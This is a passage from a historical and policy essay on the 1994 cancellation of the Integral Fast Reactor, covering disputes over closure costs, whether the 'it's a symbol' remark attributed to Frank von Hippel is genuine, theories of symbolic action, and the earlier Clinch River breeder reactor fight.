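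Gibbons's staff thought the value was close to zero. By then the programme's main justification was that fast reactors could destroy the plutonium and similar long-lived elements in used fuel from ordinary power stations. The staff calculated that this would take 30 to 100 large reactors, each costing 50 to 100 per cent more to build than an ordinary one, for a total construction cost of more than $100 billion. They did not think American utilities would buy such reactors or want a reprocessing plant at every site.

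They also thought it would take hundreds of years to cut the amount of these elements by a factor of 100. A fast reactor splits only a small part of its plutonium each year, while the rest sits in the core or the recycling plant. If the system holds 50 times what the reactors destroy in a year, the stock falls by 2 per cent annually. If the fleet shrinks along with the stock, reaching a hundredth of the original amount takes about 230 years. All that time, the staff pointed out, people would be handling plutonium that someone could steal or spill.

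That is a serious objection to the plan for disposing of waste. It is a weaker objection to the IFR as insurance, since a country that needed breeders for electricity would want to keep plutonium in use, and the time needed to destroy it would not matter. Finishing the research also did not require a commitment of $100 billion. The staff were estimating the cost of the whole undertaking, much as O'Leary did with her $2.9 billion, while Till was estimating the cost of the next few years.

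They had a reason to look further ahead, though, because a successful demonstration would have made the next stage harder to refuse. For example, an official might believe that the ALMR's later stages would cost $2.9 billion and produce $0.9 billion in benefits, a net loss of $2 billion. If a successful demonstration raises the chance that Congress will fund those stages from 10 to 30 per cent, the official should expect it to cost the country 20 per cent of $2 billion, or $400 million. The official would then reject the demonstration even if it cost nothing extra, unless the knowledge were worth more than $400 million for other reasons. By the same calculation, an official who expected $4.9 billion in benefits would find the demonstration worth an additional $400 million.

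The administration's view of plutonium made the project's success even less welcome. The Bangor Daily News reported that O'Leary called the project incompatible with American interests abroad. It also reported that Till had told a Senate committee the previous summer that scientists would need only weeks to convert the reactor from burning plutonium to breeding it. If so, any proof that Argonne had a good way to destroy plutonium would almost certainly also show that it had a good way to make it.

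One can object that this is a poor way to treat evidence. If a successful experiment would have persuaded Congress to build the next reactor, perhaps the case for building it would really have been better, and officials who opposed it could have argued against it then. But the officials had some grounds for doubting that they would get a fair chance, because senators had repeatedly taken money meant for closing the programme and used it to run the programme. Till saw a choice between closing the programme now and letting it finish first, but Gibbons's staff probably thought that if it was allowed to finish, it would never close.

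This also limits what the cost argument could achieve. The administration did not want the result Till was offering and did not believe his price. He also promised to stop afterwards, but neither he nor anyone else could guarantee that. A more accurate estimate of F − S would have settled only the disagreement over price.

### What closing actually cost

O'Leary intended to end the programme but keep the laboratory open. At a hearing on 8 March 1994, printed in the House Subcommittee on Energy and Power's *DOE's Fiscal Year 1995 Budget* (1994), she said she wanted to keep the scientists at Argonne's Illinois site and some of those in Idaho. They would work on questions the National Academy of Sciences had raised about the long-term disposal of plutonium. Phil Sharp, who chaired the hearing, commended her for proposing to end the ALMR, while Carlos Moorhead, a California Republican, thought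 the country was "short-changing our future".

Argonne had emptied EBR-II of fuel by December 1996, about 26 months after the shutdown and ahead of the department's schedule. The White House was right to suspect that three years was too long, but the work finished only about ten months sooner than that, a much smaller speedup than Gibbons's staff had imagined.

The sodium was much harder to dispose of. Several western European countries got rid of theirs in the sea, which the Department of Energy considered unacceptable, so Argonne had to develop a way to turn radioactive sodium into a form it could bury on land. It abandoned its first method for another. In fiscal year 1999, the staff processed 942 barrels before discovering by accident that some of the product did not meet the specifications for disposal. They had to test every barrel and treat about 60 again, which cost roughly $1.5 million.

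*Experimental Breeder Reactor II Termination Activities* (2000), an audit by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, provides the best available test of Till's forecast of $450 million over five years. The auditors found that the department had provided about $444 million for "termination" since October 1994. If that total covers the six fiscal years from 1995 to 2000, it averages $74 million a year, about the same as the IFR's average of $73 million a year while it was running. This comparison does not adjust for inflation, and the IFR figure also includes work in Illinois.

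However, only about $55 million of the $444 million had gone on closing EBR-II. The rest had kept up the Idaho site and paid for a research project on treating the reactor's used fuel. The auditors called the label "termination" misleading, and the department changed it in its next budget request. (They were less reliable on the politics. They date Congress's order to end the programme to February 1994, four months before the Senate voted to keep it, and may have mistaken a proposal printed in the Congressional Record for a decision.)

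The $55 million is also uncertain. Argonne kept its accounts by department and did not track what it spent on closing the reactor, so the figure is an estimate it supplied afterwards. The work was also unfinished. The laboratory had first expected to be done by September 1998 and was now expecting March 2002. Some of the money seems to have had nothing to do with EBR-II, since the 181,000 gallons of sodium in the project included 77,000 from Fermi 1, an older breeder in Michigan.

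The auditors blamed the slow progress on the department, which had let Argonne run the closure like a research programme, with no set budget for the reactor and no approved plan until December 1998. Officials answered that the work had been research, because nobody had processed sodium like this before. They had a point, but that doesn't seem to explain why they took nearly four years to approve a plan when Argonne had been submitting plans since February 1995.

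How this affects Till's claim depends on what would have happened to the Idaho site. Guards, maintenance crews and shielded workshops cost money whether the reactor is running or closing. If the government was going to pay for them anyway, they add the same amount to the cost of finishing and the cost of stopping, and the extra cost of the research is fairly small. This is roughly what happened, and Till was close to right about how much the government would spend.

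But he was describing what it would choose to spend, and most of that was not needed to close the reactor. If Congress had been willing and able to shut the whole site for about $55 million, finishing at $450 million would have cost almost $400 million more. The realistic difference was smaller, because the site still needed staff to guard the used fuel and drain EBR-II. Politics also ruled out shutting the whole site. According to the talking points, Idaho's governor had leverage over the Department of Energy because the state stored used fuel from the navy's reactors, and both he and Idaho's senators were pressing for the programme to continue.

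### The fuel left behind

Argonne continued pyroprocessing after Congress ended the IFR. The reactor left about 26 metric tons of used fuel with sodium sealed inside, which the Department of Energy said it could not safely bury untreated. Lyman (2017), in *The Pyroprocessing Files*, calls the work a "consolation prize" for the Idaho laboratory. Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes reprocessing, and he based his account on internal documents the group obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

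In 2000 the Department of Energy announced in its *Record of Decision* that it would treat the EBR-II fuel by pyroprocessing in Idaho. It expected to finish by 2007. By the end of September 2016 it had treated about 15 per cent of the fuel and spent over $210 million, or around $50,000 per kilogram. Lyman calculated that at this rate the work would last until the end of the century and cost over $1 billion more.

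The department had also promised Idaho to remove all used fuel from the state by 2035. To treat the remaining 22 tons by then, it would have had to work four or five times as fast as it had since 2000. The documents show that officials knew they were falling behind, even as they kept saying publicly that they could meet the deadline. In the spring of 2025, the department and Idaho's governor, Brad Little, agreed to waive parts of the 1995 settlement with the state (Barber, 2025, *Idaho, DOE announce ‘targeted waiver’ of settlement agreement*).

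Lyman thinks the process turned one kind of difficult waste into three. The recovered uranium contained too much plutonium to go into new fuel without further cleaning, so it was piling up in storage. The salt bath had been collecting plutonium and fission products for 20 years. The laboratory was reconsidering its plan to turn that salt into a durable ceramic, and might instead let it harden and bury it in New Mexico. The third waste was scrap metal from the fuel tubes, contaminated with sodium and fission products.

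He takes this as evidence that the IFR's fuel cycle was never close to practical. He points out that the Idaho workers had an easier job than the IFR would have required, because they had to separate uranium from waste but didn't have to recover plutonium and make it into new fuel. The record does make Till's schedule for the demonstration look optimistic. If the process had been nearly ready in 1994, one would expect the workers to have treated more than 4 tons in two decades.

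It is not a fair trial of the IFR, though. The $210 million works out to $10 million to $13 million a year, well below the programme's old budget, and no reactor was waiting for the product. A plant that runs slowly also has a high cost per kilogram, because its staff draw salaries however little fuel they treat. Finishing the demonstration might have shown whether the trouble lay in the chemistry or in the government's half-hearted funding. That information would have had some value even to opponents of the IFR, who could have used a failed demonstration to stop the department from choosing pyroprocessing in 2000.

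The cleanup may not have been necessary. Almost 90 per cent of the fuel came from the blanket and was only lightly irradiated, and the department acknowledged that there were simpler ways to remove the sodium from it. According to Lyman, the department never firmly established that burying the fuel untreated would be unsafe. So at least part of the cost of stopping the IFR was money the department chose to spend on continuing part of the program.

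### The people and the reactors that came after

The termination money kept some of the Idaho staff together by giving them different work. People who had designed cores and tested fuel no longer had a reactor to test it in. It is hard to say how many of them left the field, because the auditors counted dollars and barrels but not staff. The cost estimates understate the loss, since F and S cover only what the government pays. When a team breaks up, a good deal of unwritten knowledge is lost, and a later government that wants the technology has to pay to learn it again.

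The United States has had no fast reactor for testing fuel and materials since EBR-II closed. The Department of Energy later planned to build a replacement in Idaho, the Versatile Test Reactor, which would also have been sodium-cooled. Congress stopped funding the project in fiscal year 2022.

Private companies have taken up parts of the design. GE Hitachi has promoted a system much like the IFR, and TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is building a sodium-cooled reactor, Natrium, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Natrium is to run on metal fuel, as EBR-II did, and this was the part of the IFR that Argonne had tested most thoroughly. Recycling the fuel was the least developed and most controversial part, and TerraPower does not plan to do it.

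Washington has meanwhile become friendlier to recycling. Members of both parties introduced the Nuclear REFUEL Act in the House and Senate in June 2025, according to Power Magazine. Under current law a reprocessing plant counts as a "production facility", which makes it harder to license. The bill would exempt plants that never isolate pure plutonium, writing into law the distinction on which Argonne had based its case for the IFR. A Senate committee approved the bill unchanged that October, but the full Senate had not voted on it when the magazine reported on it.

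In April 2026 the Department of Energy invited companies to propose a recycling project at the Idaho laboratory, on land it would lease to them. They would extract uranium from used defence fuel and turn it into fuel for advanced reactors, and bidding was due to close on 19 June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE cleanup office continues work on defense waste recycling demo project* (2026). The department wants the uranium because several of the new designs need more highly enriched fuel than ordinary power stations use. Recycling therefore has a buyer, which the IFR did not have in 1994.

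## Who said "it's a symbol", and what a symbolic reason is

People remember the cost argument mainly for the reply to it. In the usual version, Till tells a White House adviser that closing the programme would cost more than finishing it and mothballing the reactor, and the adviser answers, "I know; it's a symbol. It has to go." The adviser is Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked in the White House science office in 1993 and 1994 and later co-wrote a critical history of fast reactors with Cochran and others. If he did say this, a government official knowingly chose to pay extra to get rid of something useful.

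### Where the words come from

Most readers meet the story in a popular online encyclopaedia, whose editors have changed the speaker. An older version of the article attributed the words "I know; it's a symbol" to President Clinton, with a note that the claim needed a citation. The version online in 2026 attributes the longer reply to von Hippel and names Till as the person who told the story, but still cites no book, interview or document. A copy from June 2012 covers the politics of the cancellation, including Kerry's and O'Leary's opposition, but does not contain the remark, so the words may well have been added almost two decades after the conversation.

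When a quotation is reattributed, it usually goes to a more famous speaker, but this one went from a president to a little-known official. That slightly favours the newer version, because an editor who made that change probably had a reason. But the reason could have been another unsourced retelling.

Till had at least two good opportunities to tell the story himself. About two years after the reactor closed, Frontline's interviewer asked him on what grounds the government had cancelled the IFR. He answered that officials saw no further need for research on nuclear power, and did not mention von Hippel, a symbol or the cost of closing. In a 2007 lecture he described the programme's last year in some detail, but again left out the remark. He named Kerry as an opponent but referred to the people inside the administration only as "my friends, the anti-nukes".

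This is weak evidence against the story. Till may have felt he shouldn't quote a private conversation in public, and he may have told the story to friends who passed it on. But he believed the closure had nothing to do with the budget, and the story would have illustrated that about as well as anything could.

### Von Hippel's account

*Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2020) is a long interview about von Hippel's time in government. He joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Gibbons ran, as an assistant director for national security in September 1993 and left at the end of 1994. He started with a staff of seven and a view of the White House, but by the end he and his deputy shared one desk. He blamed this on not trying hard enough to make his boss look good. He lists the end of American breeder research among the issues he contributed to.

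Von Hippel's account confirms half of the story. A group of "breeder advocates" from Argonne came to see him and argued that shutting down EBR-II would cost more than operating it. That is a stronger claim than Till made to a newspaper in May 1994, when he said the two costs were equal. Von Hippel does not name his visitors, so Till may or may not have been one of them.

Von Hippel remembers his own response differently. The visitors explained that workers could take only a certain number of fuel assemblies out of the reactor each year, so emptying the core and the blanket around it would take more than three years. He added up the yearly removals and found that in three years the workers would have taken out more assemblies than the reactor contained. The visitors then admitted that they planned to put in fresh assemblies as the old ones came out, which makes sense if a reactor will keep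 running but is odd if it is being closed. He later told his students at Princeton about the meeting to show why a policy analyst should be able to add.

Von Hippel remembers rejecting the cost claim, but the "I know" in the quotation implies that he accepted it. A document from the time supports his account. He recalls briefing O'Leary indirectly, through her meetings with Gibbons, and cites a paper he wrote in 1993. That paper is almost certainly the talking points for Gibbons's lunch with O'Leary that November, where Gibbons was to question Argonne's estimate of how long it would take to unload the fuel. If so, von Hippel was also the member of Gibbons's staff who had calculated how many fast reactors it would take to destroy the country's used fuel.

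Von Hippel has a stake in this too. The anecdote flatters him, and he had been telling it for years. His memory is also imperfect, since a caption in the interview dates EBR-II's startup to 1969, about five years too late. In 2020 he also had nothing to gain by admitting that he had once called a working reactor a symbol. His 1995 paper, *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, describes the same job only months after he left it and does not mention EBR-II.

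### Till as a witness

Till had directed the programme for ten years and had seen its team "scattered to the winds", as he put it, so he had good reason to think badly of the people who ended it. But he doesn't seem like someone who would make up a conversation. He opened his 2007 lecture with a warning about people's tendency to overrate their own efforts, and he volunteered that his team had not yet established one key step in recycling the fuel at full scale.

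His memory for other people's words is less reliable. In the Frontline interview he paraphrased Clinton's dismissal of nuclear research and correctly placed it in the president's first year. By 2007 he was dating it to 1994, when the administration actually turned against the IFR, and giving an inaccurate direct quotation instead of a paraphrase.

Others have made similar mistakes about the same speech. *Plutonium Fuel Cycle*, an Atomic Insights article by a pro-nuclear writer, places Clinton's pledge in his inaugural address, four weeks too early. Idaho National Laboratory's history gets both the words and the year right.

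If Till remembered von Hippel's reply the way he remembered the president's speech, the conversation took place and the gist may be right, but the wording is probably Till's own. Von Hippel could easily have told a visitor from Argonne that the government had to think about what the reactor stood for, because he believed that and voiced his opinions freely. He is much less likely to have agreed about the cost. Anyone who quotes the remark should say that it comes second-hand, from a man von Hippel had helped to defeat, and that nobody has produced a record of it from the time.

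### The reactor as a way to express a stance

Even if von Hippel used exactly those words, we can't tell from them what he thought the reactor symbolized. He might have wanted the government to express its disapproval of plutonium, whatever the consequences. He might have wanted to influence other countries by example. Or he might have disliked the IFR because it resembled earlier breeders.

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to explain how expressing a stance can be a reason to act in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He argued that an act can stand for something else, and that people then credit the act with some of the value of what it stands for. He called this symbolic utility. For example, some people keep supporting anti-drug measures that don't work, because the measures stand for the goal of reducing drug use. Nozick thought that a rational person could give some weight to such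 meanings, and he included them in a formula for the "decision-value" of an act A:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is the expected utility of what the act causes, EEU is the expected utility of what the act is evidence for, and SU is the act's symbolic utility. The three Ws are the weights a person gives to each.

In the story, closing the IFR costs more than finishing it. Suppose the difference is $100 million, and set aside the evidential term so that everything can be measured in dollars. An official who gives equal weight to consequences and symbols should close the reactor if the gesture is worth more than $100 million to them. An official who gives symbols a tenth as much weight as consequences should close it only if the gesture is worth more than $1 billion. On this reading, the reply to Till makes sense. He had shown that closing the reactor would cost more,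 and the official thought the symbolic value outweighed the extra cost.

The formula doesn't limit the symbolic term or its weight, so an official could defend closing any project at any price by insisting that the gesture mattered enough. This is less of a problem when people pay for their own gestures, but the Department of Energy was spending public money, and the reactor meant different things to different members of the public. To Till, nuclear research was a chance "to do something for mankind". If officials may count what the closure meant to its supporters, they should also count what it meant to him and his colleagues, and there is no obvious way to subtract one from the other.

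Von Hippel himself seems to have cared about which materials people handled and who might get hold of them. In 1994 he became the White House advocate for another Argonne programme, which helped research reactors switch from weapon-grade uranium to a kind that is no use for bombs. That year Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee wanted to build a multibillion-dollar research reactor fuelled with weapon-grade uranium, and von Hippel pressed for an independent study of whether it could run nearly as well on the safer kind. Someone who mainly wanted to make a gesture against nuclear technology would have had little interest in the answer.

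### The reactor as an example to other countries

Von Hippel's 1995 article is better evidence that he thought about symbols in terms of their effects. It discusses a treaty to ban nuclear tests, which he said was "supposed to symbolize an understanding that nuclear weapons are not useable". He worried that if the treaty allowed small explosions, countries without nuclear weapons could conclude that the search for usable ones was still going on. The symbol mattered to him because other governments would interpret it and act on it.

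Carter applied the same thinking to plutonium. He hoped to persuade other countries to follow the United States in giving it up as a civilian fuel, according to both von Hippel and Kurokawa's interview and Idaho National Laboratory.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, examined this sort of reasoning in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996). He observed that legislators often pass laws partly to make a statement. A ban on littering, for instance, can change behaviour even if the police hardly enforce it, because it strengthens the feeling that decent people don't litter. Sunstein thought the best argument for such laws was that they can change social norms in this way. If a law has bad effects, he argued, making a good statement is not enough to justify it.

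By his standard, closing the IFR as an example was justified only if it changed what other countries did. Suppose closing it adds C to the government's costs, and H is the harm done if one more country gets nuclear weapons through reprocessing. If nothing else is at stake, closing it is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of that harm by more than C/H. If C is $100 million and H is $1 trillion, the probability must fall by more than one in 10,000. Nobody could observe so small a change, so we can only look for larger effects by checking whether other governments visibly responded.

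The countries that already reprocessed mostly continued to do so. In 1993 Britain was about to open a new reprocessing plant, THORP, although it already had 50 tons of separated plutonium and no plan for using it. Von Hippel drafted a memo suggesting that Britain keep its foreign customers' money and used fuel, and give them plutonium and waste from its existing stocks instead. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, warned him that this would only make the British angrier about American policy. Gibbons read the memo over the telephone to William Waldegrave, the British science minister, but Britain opened the plant anyway.

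Russia also kept reprocessing. Its stock of civilian plutonium grew from about 24 tons in 1994 to about 57 tons at the end of 2018, and it completed a prototype breeder in 2015. By the time of the interview, India had nearly finished one and China had begun building one.

An example might have more influence on governments that have not yet started, or it might work by removing an excuse. In February 1994, the month the administration asked Congress to close the IFR, von Hippel was in Shanghai for a meeting of Chinese, Indian and Pakistani experts that he had helped arrange. The Indians suggested that everyone discuss how hypocritical it was of the United States to urge others to do without nuclear weapons. So foreign experts did notice what the Americans did at home. But their complaint was about the United States' thousands of nuclear weapons, and closing a 20-megawatt reactor in Idaho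 was unlikely to satisfy them.

Von Hippel's work on research reactors suggests that an example also needs to give others practical reasons to follow it. By the end of 2018, 34 of the 56 countries that had once had reactors running on highly enriched uranium had got rid of all but a kilogram of it. The United States had been converting its own reactors, but it had also developed replacement fuels and helped pay to convert reactors that the Soviet Union had exported. A 1992 law required foreign operators who bought highly enriched fuel from the United States to promise to switch when a suitable replacement was ready. The closure of EBR-II, by contrast, offered other governments nothing in return for following.

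Sunstein's theory also doesn't fit this case well, because he was writing about people who live under the same laws and care what their neighbours think. A foreign government may not notice that a programme is missing from an American spending bill, and it has its own uranium supply and enemies to think about. Von Hippel knew that arguments about leading by example often fail to persuade. Speaking about the navy, he said that military officials find them "too speculative" and give them little weight.

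If the gesture is justified by its effects, calling it symbolic adds little. The justification is a prediction about foreign policy, which people can dispute like any other. Till briefly disputed it in his Frontline interview. He allowed that if people got used to plutonium as an ordinary fuel, it might lose some of its terror and tempt someone to misuse it, but he thought this far-fetched and much less important than the energy the country would gain. He and von Hippel agreed that the way a country treats plutonium could affect how others see it, but disagreed about how much that mattered.

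### The resemblance to earlier breeders

Supporters of the IFR usually take the remark to mean that other reactors' reputations hurt theirs. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman distinguished symbols that simply refer to facts, such as accident statistics, from "condensation symbols", which gather many emotions into one word or event. "Breeder" and "plutonium" had probably become condensation symbols by 1994. They could remind people of the bomb, Chernobyl and an expensive failure in Tennessee, even if the IFR had little to do with any of these. According to Idaho National Laboratory, opponents saw the IFR as one more plutonium breeder, and the letters that White and Haack collected support this.

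Von Hippel had long opposed breeders, and had supplied Carter's White House with analysis against the Clinch River reactor. In a letter about the federal breeder programme, he urged an official to take the spread of nuclear weapons into account, and enclosed material on how "the breeder was originally sold". When he arrived in Washington in 1993, he saw the work at EBR-II as the remnant of that programme, and he still talks about Idaho's "breeder dream".

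He had some grounds for this, since the IFR was a breeder. Till told his Canadian audience in 2007 that breeding was fundamental to the reactor's long-term purpose, and that the new design would breed substantially better than the old one. Anyone who objected to breeders because they would fill the world with plutonium had the same objection to the IFR. The only unfair part was assuming that every other complaint about breeders applied too, such as the fear that a loss of cooling would melt the core, or that the plant would produce pure plutonium.

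Von Hippel addressed what was new about the design. He argued that a country could separate plutonium from the IFR's recycled mixture much more easily than from ordinary used fuel. This is plausible, because the recycling would already have removed most of the fission products whose radiation makes used fuel hard to handle. He and Jungmin Kang published the analysis in 2005, so it can't have influenced anyone's vote in 1994, although congressional advisers had raised a related worry at the time. He also thought that burning the plutonium in waste was pointless, since other radioactive elements account for most of the danger from deeply buried fuel. He may have been wrong about either point, but he wasn't mistaking the IFR for something else.

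Edelman also claimed, more broadly, that governments often give the general public a reassuring symbol while organised interests get the money. Some of what followed the IFR's cancellation fits this surprisingly well. Opponents of plutonium got an official termination, while the Idaho site received most of the money the Department of Energy spent on what it called termination.

Edelman's theory fits the cancellation a little too easily, though. It would have worked just as well if Congress had kept the reactor running and written stern language about plutonium into the bill. It also depends on there being a public to reassure, and few Americans had ever heard of the IFR. The groups that had campaigned against it were well organised, and they got a tangible result, because EBR-II never ran again.

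### If he did say it

The remark cannot explain how the policy began, because Clinton's speech dismissing nuclear research and the House vote of June 1993 both came before von Hippel started work that September. Till himself told Frontline that the administration made the decision in its early weeks, softened it for a year and then returned to it. Von Hippel may well have helped persuade the administration to return to it. He had an argument ready and had found a mistake in Argonne's case, and Gibbons could take both to O'Leary.

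He was still two levels below O'Leary, whom he named when asked who decided to shut down EBR-II, and even she needed Congress to agree. Most of the representatives who voted against the programme had probably never met him, and many had their own reasons, including wanting to cut spending. Terry Lash, who ran the Department of Energy's reactor programmes, had previously worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed breeders. His appointment fits Till's complaint that old opponents had moved into government, but according to Atomic Insights, the reason Lash gave for closing the IFR was the risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

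If the quotation is genuine, the price of finishing did not decide the matter for von Hippel, one influential adviser, and Argonne could not have changed his advice with a better estimate. The quotation would not show that the government accepted Till's figures, or that he had no other reasons, since the talking points contain several.

Coming from von Hippel, "it's a symbol" was probably shorthand for a belief about how other countries respond to what the United States does, although people who retell the story tend to hear it as an admission that there was no real reason. Till could have challenged that belief, but only by talking about Britain, India and Russia, and by von Hippel's account the visitors from Argonne had come to talk about the cost of unloading fuel.

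## The Clinch River breeder reactor, 1977 to 1983

In 1977, President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, largely to set an example for other countries, but Congress would not let him. The reactor was planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and would have supplied 350 megawatts of electricity, more than 17 times as much as EBR-II. Like the IFR, it would have used sodium as its coolant and bred plutonium, but it was a demonstration plant, meant to show electric utilities that breeders were nearly ready for them to buy.

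Clinch River's supporters had also treated it as a symbol. President Richard Nixon, who launched the project in 1971, called it a "flagship", according to *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019). Henry Sokolski, a nuclear proliferation analyst, helped run the campaign against the project. One of Nixon's advisers told him that the president had asked the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) whether the breeder would be another supersonic airliner, a project that Congress was about to refuse to fund. By the adviser's account, the official said it certainly would not, and Nixon replied, "All right, but we are going to go ahead with Clinch River anyway."

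### Carter's veto

In his April 1977 statement on reprocessing, Carter also promised to give priority to other breeder designs. He suspended the licensing of Clinch River and proposed spending $33 million to close it. The House rejected that plan by 246 votes to 162, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor I* (1977). In July the Senate defeated a similar proposal from Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, by 49 to 38, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 275*.

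The House came much closer to making industry share the cost overruns. Representative Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed that once the cost passed $2.5 billion, the government should pay no more than half of any further overrun and industry should pay the rest. His proposal lost 206 to 196, according to LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977). Sharing costs is easier to vote for than closing a project, but the result suggests that the reactor was already more vulnerable on cost than on plutonium.

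Congress then passed a bill authorising $80 million for Clinch River, and on 5 November Carter vetoed it, his first veto as president. His message, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Veto—S. 1811* (1977), gave proliferation as a reason but also called the plant technically obsolete and economically unsound. He wrote that finishing it would cost taxpayers another $1.4 billion, although forecasts of the growth in demand for nuclear electricity by 2000 had fallen to a third of their 1970 level. He promised to continue research on breeders. Although the message gave several reasons for the veto, an energy official told reporters that concern about proliferation had "overwhelmed" everything else.

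According to a trade magazine account reprinted in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Clinch River in the Spotlight* (2022), congressional leaders had asked Carter not to veto the authorisation bill because they thought a veto would be mainly "symbolic", meaning that it would not stop the reactor. Congress authorises programmes in one bill and provides the money in another, and the money for Clinch River was in a spending bill that nobody expected Carter to veto. If he signed the spending bill and then asked Congress to cancel the reactor's share, a simple majority could refuse, whereas overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

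Carter's critics also disputed his prediction about other countries. Senator Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, argued that the United States would lose its influence over how the world controlled plutonium if it refused to build breeders while others went ahead. The chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that was to run the plant, expected Americans to end up buying breeders from France. The magazine's editorial was headed "Clinch River: A significant symbol", and its editor complained that solar had replaced nuclear as the favoured energy source.

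The project received its funding. *Breeder Politics*, a student opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson from May 1978, says the project's supporters obtained a report from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, that Carter's plan was inconsistent with the law authorising the reactor, so he would need a new law to end it and could not just leave it out of his budget. The article also says the administration had by then shifted to economic arguments, to the delight of lobbyists for Westinghouse, the reactor's builder, who found them easier to answer.

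GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) calls the result a "stalemate". Carter could keep builders off the site but could not stop the project from ordering and storing major components.

### Who paid when the price rose

In 1971 the AEC estimated that Clinch River would cost $400 million, and the utilities pledged $257 million of that. They never raised the pledge, although interest was expected to bring it to about $340 million.

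| Year | Estimated total cost | $257 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $400 million | 64% |
| 1972 | $699 million | 37% |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | 15% |
| 1977 | $2.2 billion | 12% |
| 1981 | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| 1982 | $3.6 billion | 7% |
| 1983 | Over $4 billion | 6% |

According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983), the 1972 cost estimate was based on manufacturers' conceptual designs and more than doubled when engineers produced detailed ones. Under the contract, the government paid virtually all of any increase. Between 1972 and 1983 the total cost rose almost sixfold, while the government's part rose almost ninefold, from $422 million to about $3.7 billion. If Coughlin had won his vote in 1977, industry would have owed about $750 million more by 1983.

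This arrangement gave the utilities little reason to object. *The Clinch River Folly* (Sokolski, 1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes an unnamed industry executive who said that they supported the project because it cost them almost nothing and was "the ultimate test of government's commitment to nuclear power". They had paid only $122 million by then, half of it in services rather than cash. (LCV later wrote that they had cut their pledge to 3 per cent of the cost. The pledge had not changed, but $122 million is about 3 per cent of $4 billion.)

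GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) accepted the figures for construction and major components but found that the department had left out the cost of the plutonium to fuel the reactor. Sokolski put that cost at between $250 million and $1 billion. He added interest on the government's borrowing, delays, and part of the cost of plants to make and reprocess the fuel, and reached a total of $8 billion to $11 billion. Most of these costs, though real, were also missing from the 1971 estimate. The official estimates rose about tenfold, and his later statement that the price had risen twentyfold compares an estimate that excluded most of these costs with one that included them.

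General inflation also explains much of the increase. American consumer prices rose by more than 60 per cent between 1977 and 1983, while the cost estimate for Clinch River rose by a little over 80 per cent. The comparison is rough because the estimates already allowed for some inflation, but most of the real increase seems to have come before Carter's veto. Congress had known about that earlier increase for six years when it cancelled the reactor.

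### The shortage that did not come

The case for Clinch River depended on a forecast that the country would build so many ordinary reactors that it would run out of cheap uranium. In 1974 the AEC expected about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, and thought that American uranium could support less than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors. Cochran and colleagues point out that actual capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts. Electricity prices rose in the 1970s, so people used less electricity than the utilities expected, and the utilities cancelled reactors. Uranium prices rose too, which encouraged prospecting, and rich deposits were found in Canada and Australia. The highest official forecast for 2000 had once been 1,500 gigawatts, but by 1982 the Commerce Department estimated 105.

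A breeder saves uranium but costs more to build, and fuel is only 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of electricity from an ordinary reactor. The French, who had the most experience, expected a mature breeder to cost 1.68 times as much as an ordinary reactor. If construction accounts for 70 cents of every dollar spent on ordinary nuclear electricity and fuel for 15 cents, the breeder adds about 48 cents in construction costs and saves at most 15 cents on fuel. Fuel for ordinary reactors would have to more than triple in price before the breeder broke even, even if the breeder's own fuel were free. Raw uranium is only part of the cost of fuel, so its price would have to rise much further. In the most favourable analysis that Sokolski found, the uranium price had to rise tenfold, and in others the average was nearly eighteenfold.

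Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) cites a Congressional Research Service review that found breeders were unlikely to be economic before 2020. By then, supporters had switched to arguing that the country must not fall behind other nations. But West Germany's breeder project was short of money, and the French programme had also run into financial trouble.

### Conservatives change sides

When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, he exempted Clinch River from his budget cuts and restarted its licensing. His budget director, David Stockman, had opposed the reactor on economic grounds as a congressman (LCV, 1981). Howard Baker of Tennessee, the new Senate majority leader, also protected the reactor. Bumpers recalled in the U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Waste Policy Act Amendments* (1997) that he had felt outmatched when opposing Baker.

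Baker's support also helped the reactor's opponents gain an ally. Sokolski joined the Heritage Foundation in 1981 and testified against the reactor, although Heritage supported it. When Heritage's research director, Phil Truluck, asked him to explain why, Sokolski asked why a group that disliked Baker was supporting the most expensive public works project in the country, in Baker's state. Truluck had not known where the project was. Within two days, Truluck had arranged for Sokolski to write a paper against it.

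Sokolski was recalling this almost four decades later, and he probably gives Heritage too large a part. The House science committee had voted 22 to 18 against further funding in May 1981, when conservatives were already calling the reactor a boondoggle, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*. But *Science* reported a similar story circulating in Washington in the summer of 1982, that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for pushing through a tax increase. Sokolski did not deny this to the magazine, but said the waste of money mattered more.

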